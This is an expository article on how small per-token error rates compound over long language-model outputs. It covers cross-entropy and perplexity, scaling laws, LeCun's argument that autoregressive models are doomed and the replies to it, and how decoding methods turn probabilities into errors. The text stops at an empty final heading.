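# How Small Per-Token Errors Compound over Long Outputs of Language Models

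## How a language model writes and how its loss is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. To produce each one, the network takes in all the text so far, including its own output, and computes how probable each possible next token is. A long answer, a mathematical proof or a computer program can run to thousands of tokens. So can the record of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task step by step with software tools. Such a long output succeeds only if many steps go right, or if later steps repair the ones that went wrong. Researchers who study compounding errors try to determine how quickly the chance of success falls as the output grows, and what can slow the fall.

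Developers follow a model's training by its loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token of a text, averaged over the tokens. A difference of a hundredth of a nat (the usual unit of loss) corresponds to a change of about one percent in the probability that a model typically gives to the next token. Yet two models whose average losses differ by this amount can differ greatly in how often they finish a long task.

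### Tokens and generation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In practice, models predict tokens rather than words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Token counts and per-token averages therefore depend on how a system splits its text.

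The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the program picks "all", it appends the word to the context and runs the network again to get probabilities for the next word. It repeats this until the model produces a special end token, and each token it writes stays in the context for all later ones. This process is called autoregressive generation.

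A separate decoding rule chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is "all" in the example. The same model with the same context therefore produces the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15 times in 100. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. Values below 1 make the most probable tokens more likely and improbable ones rarer. At 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

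### The probability of a whole text

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens with whole texts. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it reads

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The probability of the text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is exact even when the tokens are not independent, because each factor is conditioned on all the tokens before it.

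Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" with a bigram model, an old and simple kind of language model that predicts each word from only the one before it. They estimated its probabilities by counting word pairs in 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. A modern model would condition each word on the whole sentence so far, but it would multiply the probabilities in the same way. The last column below, added here, gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability.

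| Next token | Preceding word | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start of sentence) | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | I | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | want | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | English | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (end of sentence) | food | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.000031, or about 3 in 100,000. The fifth is the probability of stopping, which the model must also assign so that the probabilities of sentences of all lengths add up to 1. A good sentence can have a probability this low because people say so many different things to a restaurant guide that any one of them is rare.

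Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately, so software adds their logarithms instead. The last column adds up to 10.39, and *e* to the power of −10.39 is again 0.000031.

### Cross-entropy, nats and perplexity

Cross-entropy loss is that sum divided by the number of tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

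where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. For the restaurant sentence $L$ is 10.39 / 5, or 2.08 nats per token. A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms. Some authors use logarithms to base 2 and get bits, at about 1.44 bits to the nat. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The average can hide a good deal of unevenness: "English" alone accounts for almost two thirds of the total above.

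During training, and when researchers measure loss on new text, the model predicts each word from the true text before it. Even if the model gave its highest probability to a different word, the next prediction uses the true one. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. The loss therefore measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, not how well it continues its own.

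Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss in nats, so the restaurant sentence has a perplexity of about 8. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among about eight equally likely tokens. A model that gives red, green and blue a probability of one third each has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence of those colours. If it gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" falls to 1.89, although all three colours are still possible.

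Jurafsky and Martin trained simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, one that used the preceding word had 170, and one that used the two preceding words had 109. These perplexities correspond to losses of 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats. Perplexities can be compared fairly only between models with identical vocabularies.

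An increase of 0.01 nats in the average per-token loss multiplies perplexity by *e* to the power of 0.01, or about 1.01, so a perplexity of 8 would become 8.08. Since perplexity is one over the geometric mean of the token probabilities, that mean falls by about one percent.

### Irreducible and reducible loss

Even an ideal model would have a loss above zero. In the restaurant data, "want" is followed by "Chinese" with probability 0.0065 and by "English" with probability 0.0011. Both are good continuations of "I want", and no model can tell from those two words which cuisine the speaker will name. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes an omniscient predictor, which has the true probability of every outcome. Its expected loss is still the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains given the context.

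Write $p$ for the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ for the model's distribution. The expected loss then splits exactly into

$$-\sum_w p(w) \ln q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The first term after the equals sign is the entropy of $p$, which does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Averaged over contexts, the entropy is called the irreducible loss and the divergence is called the reducible loss, names that come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020).

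Suppose a text can continue in only two ways, with true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. A perfect model has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A model that assigns them 0.63 and 0.37 has an expected loss of 0.622 nats, of which 0.011 is reducible. In this case, a hundredth of a nat corresponds to misjudging a 70 percent chance by seven percentage points. In other cases, the same average reducible loss could come from a small error at every token or a large error at a few, and the average loss does not distinguish between them.

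The irreducible part of the loss also depends on how much context the model receives. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more of the preceding text never increases the entropy of the next token. The lowest possible loss when predicting from ten words is therefore at least as high as when predicting from a thousand.

The true distribution of human language is unknown, so researchers cannot compute its entropy directly. They estimate it by training many models of different sizes, fitting a curve to the losses and taking the level at which the curve flattens out. Henighan and colleagues state that this assumes an infinitely large network with unlimited data would reproduce the source exactly. They could estimate this level for small images but not for language, because the losses showed no clear sign of flattening, even with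 data from the largest models of 2020.

### The scaling-law formula

The regularity that makes this curve-fitting possible is the scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. The form now in common use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla:

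$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the excess loss that arises because a network of limited size can only approximate the best possible predictor, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the excess from training on a limited amount of text, with one pass over it. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

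Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the model-size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats, of which only about an eighth is reducible. Doubling the parameters on the same data would lower the predicted loss by a little under two hundredths of a nat, so the hundredth of a nat in the opening puzzle is a realistic gap between two serious models.

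These figures are rough. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit using data they reconstructed from the original plots. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the published parameters were rounded enough to bias the formula's predictions substantially. The value 1.69 is one estimate of the floor and could well be off. The formula is also less reliable far from the data used to fit it. In tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between experimental settings.

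### Likelihood, accuracy and success

Loss is an average over ordinary text, most of which does not answer a question. Researchers use other measures for questions and tasks, and it is easy to confuse one measure with another.

The likelihood of a reference answer is the probability that the model assigns to that exact answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 after "Charles", the likelihood of "Charles Darwin" is 0.54. The negative logarithm of this likelihood is the summed loss on the two tokens. The likelihood does not include the probability of answering only "Darwin", because that is a different wording.

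A grader marks the model's answer to each question right or wrong, and a benchmark reports accuracy as the share of right answers over many questions. If the right answer has a likelihood of 0.4, greedy decoding picks it when no other answer has more than 0.3, but not when a wrong answer has 0.5. Multiple-choice tests often compare only the likelihoods of the listed options. Under sampling, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

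Task success means that the whole output meets the task's criterion, for instance that a program passes its tests or that every step of a proof is valid. There may be no reference answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests. Researchers estimate the success rate by running the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task, though the two usually go together. If every step of a task must be correct, the probability of success is a product of the probabilities of doing each step correctly, much as the probability of a sentence is a product of its tokens' probabilities.

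## How success probabilities multiply over steps

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and fails unless every one of them is correct. Let $p$ be the step accuracy, here the probability of doing a step correctly when all the earlier steps were correct. The chance of getting the first two steps right is $p \times p$, and each further step multiplies it by $p$ again. After $n$ steps,

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n = (1-e)^n,$$

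where $e = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step. (From here on, the letter $e$ stands for the error rate, and exp for the exponential function.)

| Step accuracy | Success after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.0043% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.9999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Values along each diagonal are nearly the same because, when $e$ is small, the success probability $(1-e)^n$ is close to $\exp(-ne)$, which depends only on the expected number of errors, $ne$. A run with one expected error therefore succeeds about 37 percent of the time, whether it has 100 steps at an error rate of 1 percent or 10,000 steps at 0.01 percent.

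An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether a step is a token, a calculation or an action. If an agent writes 100 tokens for each action and gets each token right with probability 0.9999, it gets each action right with probability 0.99. Its chance of completing 100 actions is 37 percent, whether calculated from the token figure or the action figure.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, used this formula to argue that autoregressive language models are a dead end. He made the argument in his slides for a March 2023 debate at the university, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, in which he argued the affirmative.

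LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree that branches at every token, with a much smaller tree of correct answers inside it. He defines $e$ as the probability that any one token takes the model out of the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, however small $e$ is. On a slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), a lecture at MIT that July, he concludes that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He used the same slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard.

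Sources differ on where the formula came from. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits it to LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite the slides from the March 2023 debate. The later date seems more likely, because the MIT and Harvard slides mention the 2022 paper only in connection with the architecture LeCun proposes as a replacement.

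LeCun qualified the argument. In Twitter posts accompanying the debate slides, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He thought a real solution would need models that are just as fluent but not autoregressive. In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He added that developers can fine-tune a model to answer perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover.

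None of these slides gives a value for $e$. The 1 percent figure used in many discussions of the argument is only an illustration. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), for example, introduces the argument by calculating that, at this rate, a chain of 100 tokens would be correct only 37 percent of the time. It then objects that models write coherent text over many pages. This is good evidence against a 1 percent error rate, but not against the formula. If a model gets a 2,000-token answer right nine times out of ten, the formula implies an error rate of about 1 in 19,000 tokens.

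### The horizon formula

Sinha and colleagues turned the calculation around. Instead of fixing the length of the task and working out the chance of success, they fixed a required success rate $s$ and worked out the longest task that meets it. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so the horizon length is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{e},$$

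rounded up to a whole step. The approximation holds when $e$ is small.

For a success rate of 50 percent, $-\ln s$ is 0.69, so the horizon is about $0.69/e$. This is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent, 693 steps at 0.1 percent and 6,931 steps at 0.01 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so reducing it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

The horizon grows slowly at first and then very fast as step accuracy approaches 1. It is about 3 steps at an accuracy of 0.8 and about 7 at 0.9. Raising accuracy another nine percentage points, to 0.99, multiplies the horizon by more than ten.

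It follows that ever smaller gains in accuracy can keep the horizon growing exponentially. If the 50% horizon is to double in every period, starting from a single step, then after $t$ periods it must be $2^t$ steps, and the formula gives the step accuracy this requires:

$$p_t = 2^{-1/2^t}.$$

A horizon of 16 steps requires an accuracy of 95.8 percent, 32 steps require 97.9 percent, 64 require 98.9 percent and 128 require 99.5 percent. Doubling the horizon from 64 to 128 steps requires raising accuracy by about half a percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps.

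Sinha and colleagues connect this result with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, such growth could occur even if gains in step accuracy were diminishing. METR's data cannot confirm that this happened, because METR measured tasks by how long they take a person and did not measure step accuracy.

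### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter called Razied, who defends LeCun. Razied argues that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat", but that it "merely doubles" the length of text a model can write coherently. Sinha and colleagues start from the same equation and conclude that continued investment in larger models may be worth the cost.

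The pessimistic and optimistic readings are mathematically consistent. The pessimistic one describes a fixed model on longer and longer tasks, where the probability of success falls exponentially. If the model improves instead and the required success rate stays fixed, the horizon has no upper limit as long as $e$ keeps shrinking, which is the optimistic reading.

The pessimistic reading is stronger when failure has serious consequences. The horizon for 99 percent success is only about $0.01/e$, where $e$ is the error rate per step, which is 69 times shorter than the horizon for 50 percent success. A model with an error rate of 0.01 percent per step has an even chance of completing a task of almost 7,000 steps, but a 99 percent chance only for tasks of up to about 100 steps. A user who cannot check the result would probably care more about the 100-step limit.

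The main strength of the optimistic reading is that it shows how much a gain that looks negligible on a benchmark of short questions can matter on a long task. On a task of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, improving per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3.

Which reading better describes progress depends on how much computation it takes to halve the error rate, which the formula does not specify. Suppose, for illustration, that each halving took eight times as much computation. A thousandfold increase in computation would then lengthen the horizon only about tenfold. That is a small gain per unit of computation, but the horizon would still double at regular intervals as long as developers kept multiplying their computation at a steady rate.

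### The three assumptions

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues make the same assumptions when they derive the horizon, and call the derivation illustrative. As a baseline for seeing how much each assumption matters, an error rate of 1 percent gives a success probability of 37 percent after 100 steps, 13 percent after 200 and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

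Suppose first that the error rate drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent after 100 steps, perhaps because the hardest decisions come early. The chance of success after 1,000 steps becomes $0.99^{100} \times 0.999^{900}$, or 15 percent, which is more than 3,000 times the chance at a constant 1 percent error rate. If the rate instead rises to 2 percent after 100 steps, the chance of success after 200 steps is 5 percent rather than 13 percent. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as the task went on.

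Uneven risk across steps can have little effect on the chance of success. If 10 steps in every 100 each carry a 10 percent risk of error and the other 90 carry none, the average error rate is still 1 percent. The chance of completing 100 steps without error is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, compared with 37 percent when every step carries a 1 percent risk. A central claim of *Beyond Exponential Decay* is that the usual model fails because a small fraction of key tokens largely determines whether a text stays coherent. But that alone would not keep long outputs from failing, because the key tokens would also have to become rarer, or easier to get right, as the output grows.

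The formula requires $e$ to be the chance of an error given that none has happened so far, but it is often easier to estimate $e$ by counting the share of all steps that are wrong. These two rates are the same if errors are independent, but can differ considerably if errors cluster. Suppose that a model gets 0.5 percent of steps wrong after a correct step, but 50 percent after a wrong one. Overall, about 1 percent of its steps are wrong, as in the baseline. But it completes 100 steps without any error $0.995^{100}$ of the time, or about 61 percent, compared with 37 percent in the baseline, because its errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

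Arithmetic experiments in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provide some evidence of such dependence. Models often failed to predict the last digit of an answer when they had to generate the whole answer themselves, but they were more accurate and more confident when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that after generating wrong digits, a model may act as if its task were to continue a wrong answer.

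Dependence between steps can also make the curve steeper. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examines repetitive prediction tasks in which accuracy drops sharply once the output reaches a certain length, typically between 10 and 300. These lengths are far below the models' context limits, so a shortage of context is unlikely to be the main cause. The paper proposes a statistical model borrowed from physics in which every new position interacts with all the earlier ones, so that small errors amplify each other. This statistical model describes the drop in accuracy but does not establish its cause inside the network.

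The last assumption is that no error is ever repaired. If a model catches and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, its rate of lasting errors falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The chance of success after 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 percent, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. The chance of success still declines exponentially, but ten times more slowly. Miranda proposes to test a different mathematical model, in which a run can go off course and has some chance of returning at every later step.

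### The objections to LeCun

Most of LeCun's critics on the forum and elsewhere attack the assumption that a model cannot repair its errors. The writer Gwern, the bluntest of them, argued in the LessWrong thread that "inner monologue" is enough to refute LeCun. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer then rises and falls again, which would be impossible if errors could only accumulate.

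Gwern is right that a visible mistake need not be fatal, but LeCun's formula can still hold if $e$ counts only the errors that the model never corrects. This definition applies if the tree of correct answers includes answers in which the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, because such a mistake does not take the model out of the tree. But $e$ may then be far lower than the rate at which a reader would spot mistakes in the text, and nobody can estimate it by counting those mistakes.

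Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tested whether a Llama 3 model would correct an error by giving it the false statement that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple and letting it continue. The model wrote that this was not true and that Zuckerberg runs Facebook, but on other attempts it continued with Zuckerberg as the head of some other company. The test shows that models can recover from an error in their context, but it is far too small to show how often they do.

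Razied's defence is that models might fail to recover because they learn from text written by people, who rarely make the mistakes that models make. When a model playing chess wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, the game enters a situation that human chess books don't cover. The model then continues as if the mistake were true and drifts further from anything in those books. Razied thought that a cure would require a collection, many times larger than the internet, of model mistakes with human corrections, and that nobody was likely to produce one.

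That last step looks weaker now. As Sinha and colleagues point out, developers can train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs of its own. The model is then trained on its own mistakes without anyone having to write out the corrections. Razied also repeated the chess experiment with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and reported that it played legal moves for much longer than its predecessor had. About thirty moves in, it lost track of the board, and the three moves it then suggested were all illegal. One game is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with an error rate that is lower but still above zero.

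Another comment in the thread restates the argument without counting errors. It compares the probabilities that the true source assigns to text sampled from a model and to its own text. If the model differs from the source, the comment argues, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than genuine text as the length grows. The post replies that two long texts can differ greatly in probability while both make sense, and that making sense is what matters.

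The earlier example, in which a model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.70 and 0.30, supports the reply. Suppose that the same choice recurs at every token and that both continuations are acceptable. After 100 tokens, the model's text is typically almost 400 times less probable under the source than genuine text, even though it contains no errors. The probability can also rise. A model that uses 0.77 and 0.23 is equally far off, but its text is typically almost 400 times more probable than genuine text because it picks the common continuation too often.

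LeCun's argument still holds under two conditions. If a system makes errors that it cannot repair, and the rate of these errors never falls below some fixed level, then its chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer. This alone does not distinguish language models from the alternatives. LeCun favours systems that plan with a "world model", which predicts how an action will change the world. Sawtell-Rickson points out that these predictions are also imperfect, so their errors should accumulate over many steps too.

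LeCun was still repeating the slogan in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also has arguments that don't depend on the formula. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he names three limitations of language models, and compounding errors are not among them. He says that models that try to predict every detail cope badly with noisy data from the physical world, that language models lack a world model to plan with, and that no amount of fine-tuning can cover all the questions people might ask.

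In the same conversation, he says that systems in which a language model generates many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, much of the evidence that models can repair their errors would not count against his argument, because it comes from systems he already regards as redesigned. Miranda instead thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof, and those without one.

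## Why cross-entropy is not a per-token error rate

A good language model might have a loss of 1.7 nats per token on ordinary text, and models with losses near this regularly write sound paragraphs. If exp(−1.7), or about 0.18, were the model's chance of getting each token right, its chance of writing 100 tokens without an error would be 0.18 to the power of 100, or about $10^{-74}$. The loss therefore can't be used as a measure of step accuracy in the formula for success over many steps.

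The arithmetic is right, but it gives the probability of a different event. Roughly, $10^{-74}$ is the chance that the model, sampling freely, would reproduce one particular 100-token passage word for word. Exp(−loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in the corpus, and a different token may be just as good. Even a perfect model would almost never reproduce the passage. If the irreducible loss is 1.69 nats, as Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, its chance would be less than three times as high.

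### High loss without errors, and errors with low loss

If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, with one token for heads and one for tails, a perfect model gives each token a probability of 0.5 at every position. Its cross-entropy loss is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per token. Yet it makes no errors, because every sequence it can write is a possible record of a fair coin.

Now suppose the two tokens are "true" and "false" and the text is the answer key to an exam. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 again has a loss of 0.69 nats, but if it samples its answers, it gets half of them wrong. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next, not on whether the other token would have been acceptable.

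A model can also avoid errors while predicting text very badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a model that always outputs "I don't know". That model never states a falsehood, but its loss on ordinary text would be very high.

A model can also have a low loss and still give a wrong output. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* with a copying task, in which the model has to repeat a string of 0s and 1s exactly. Their proof covers a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If one of these models copies some string with certainty, however long the string grows, then at every sufficiently large length it miscopies another string that differs in a single bit. As the length increases, the loss on these miscopied strings approaches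 zero.

The loss is an average, so one wrong bit in a long string barely changes it. Suppose the model gets one bit wrong, giving the correct value a probability of only 0.001. That bit contributes 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 nats to the average over a string of 10,000 bits, although the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues also tested copying on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop early, but as the strings got longer, the losses on the two strings converged while the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed.

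Averaging is not the only problem, because loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. Its loss is then

$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a) \ln (1-c).$$

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident has a loss of 0.47 nats, while one that is right 85 percent of the time and always 85 percent confident has a loss of 0.42 nats. Choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the less accurate one.

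Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the maximum length in training, copies with lower losses were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with higher losses tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Loss therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to accuracy only when the inputs resemble the training data.

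Low perplexity in a model's own writing doesn't show that the writing is accurate either. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a private method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. The privately trained models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary model was more factually accurate on average.

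### The same five nats in different places

Subtracting the irreducible loss solves the problem in the coin example, because the perfect model of the coin has zero reducible loss. But reducible loss is not an error rate either. If a model with a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token writes a 500-token answer, the total is 5 nats, and the effect depends on how that loss is distributed across the tokens.

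The losses that cross-entropy measures may all fall on harmless choices of wording, such as whether to write "begin" or "start". In the earlier example, a model slightly misjudged how often to use each of two acceptable continuations. It lost about a hundredth of a nat at every token but made no errors.

Alternatively, all 5 nats may fall on one decisive token, such as a plus or minus sign in an equation, which the source always gets right. If the model gives the right sign probability $q$, the divergence at that token is $-\ln q$. Setting this equal to 5 gives $q = \exp(-5)$, or about 0.7 percent. The model predicts the other 499 tokens perfectly and has the same average loss as before, but it almost always gets the equation wrong.

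Two models whose losses differ by 0.01 nats can therefore be equally reliable, or one can succeed every time while the other fails more than 99 times in 100. Real answers contain some tokens that determine whether the answer is correct and others that don't, and only experiments can determine the proportions.

### How decoding turns probabilities into errors

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities a model computes, but the error rate also depends on the decoding method, which chooses tokens using those probabilities. Suppose exactly one token is right at each of 500 positions, and the model always gives it a probability of 0.99. Sampling picks a wrong token about once in 100 draws, so the whole output is right with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each position, so the whole output is always right. The loss is about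 0.01 nats per token in both cases.

The table below divides the same 5 nats among different numbers of required tokens. It assumes that only one wrong token competes with the right one at each of these positions.

| Where the 5 nats fall | Probability of each right token | Success with sampling | Success with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, 0.01 nats each | 0.990 | 0.7% | 100% |
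| 10 tokens, 0.5 nats each | 0.607 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 5 tokens, 1 nat each | 0.368 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 token, 5 nats | 0.007 | 0.7% | 0% |

With sampling, the chance of success is always exp(−5), because the log-probabilities of the right tokens sum to −5. Greedy decoding succeeds exactly when the right token is the most probable one at every position. In the last two rows, a wrong token is more probable at some position, so greedy decoding does worse than sampling.

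Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results between these two. When there are only two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of $q$, a temperature of $\theta$ changes this to

$$q_\theta = \frac{q^{1/\theta}}{q^{1/\theta} + (1-q)^{1/\theta}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.7, a token probability of 0.99 becomes 0.9986, and the chance of getting all 500 tokens right rises from 0.7 percent to 49 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance is 95 percent.

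Veličković and colleagues also give a simple upper limit on the risk from sampling. If the model gives every required token a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the chance of at least one wrong draw in $N$ tokens is at most $N\gamma$. This limit holds whether or not errors are independent. For 500 tokens and $\gamma$ = 0.01, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For $\gamma$ = 0.0001, the risk is at most 5 percent.

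Many systems also truncate the distribution, discarding improbable tokens before they sample. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the "unreliable tail", the many tokens that each have a very low probability but that sampling occasionally picks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token. Truncation removes the tiny pieces and stretches the others to fill the line. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95. In the 500-token example, the right token's probability exceeds this threshold, so nucleus sampling would keep only that token and never make a mistake.

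The decoding method can greatly affect accuracy. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, had models turn arithmetic expressions into word problems, from which a model had to recover the original expression. With Microsoft's Phi-4, this worked 35.7 percent of the time with greedy decoding, but only 13.9 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. For expressions nested five levels deep, the rate fell from 34.6 to 12.7 percent, while for those nested two levels deep it stayed between 53 and 63 percent. This is consistent with deeper expressions giving sampling more chances to go wrong. But greedy decoding still failed almost two thirds of the time, which means many of the errors were not caused by random sampling.

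The effect can be much smaller when the answer is short. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model scored 73.2 percent with greedy decoding and between 68.8 and 71.8 percent with two kinds of sampling.

The decoding method made little difference in two tests of programming. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 models repeatedly turned code into a description and back again until the code stopped working. The code kept working for an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested models that write programs to build three-dimensional objects. The results of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 were too close to tell apart, though all the models did worst at 2. With greedy decoding, the smaller models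 also wrote much longer reasoning before they answered.

If the stronger models had a 1 percent chance of getting each required token wrong, programs with hundreds of such tokens would almost never have worked at a temperature of 1. These models probably give most required tokens probabilities much closer to 1, or correct their mistakes while reasoning. Most of their remaining failures would then come from wrong choices to which the models assign the highest probability, and greedy decoding cannot prevent those.

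### What a low loss guarantees

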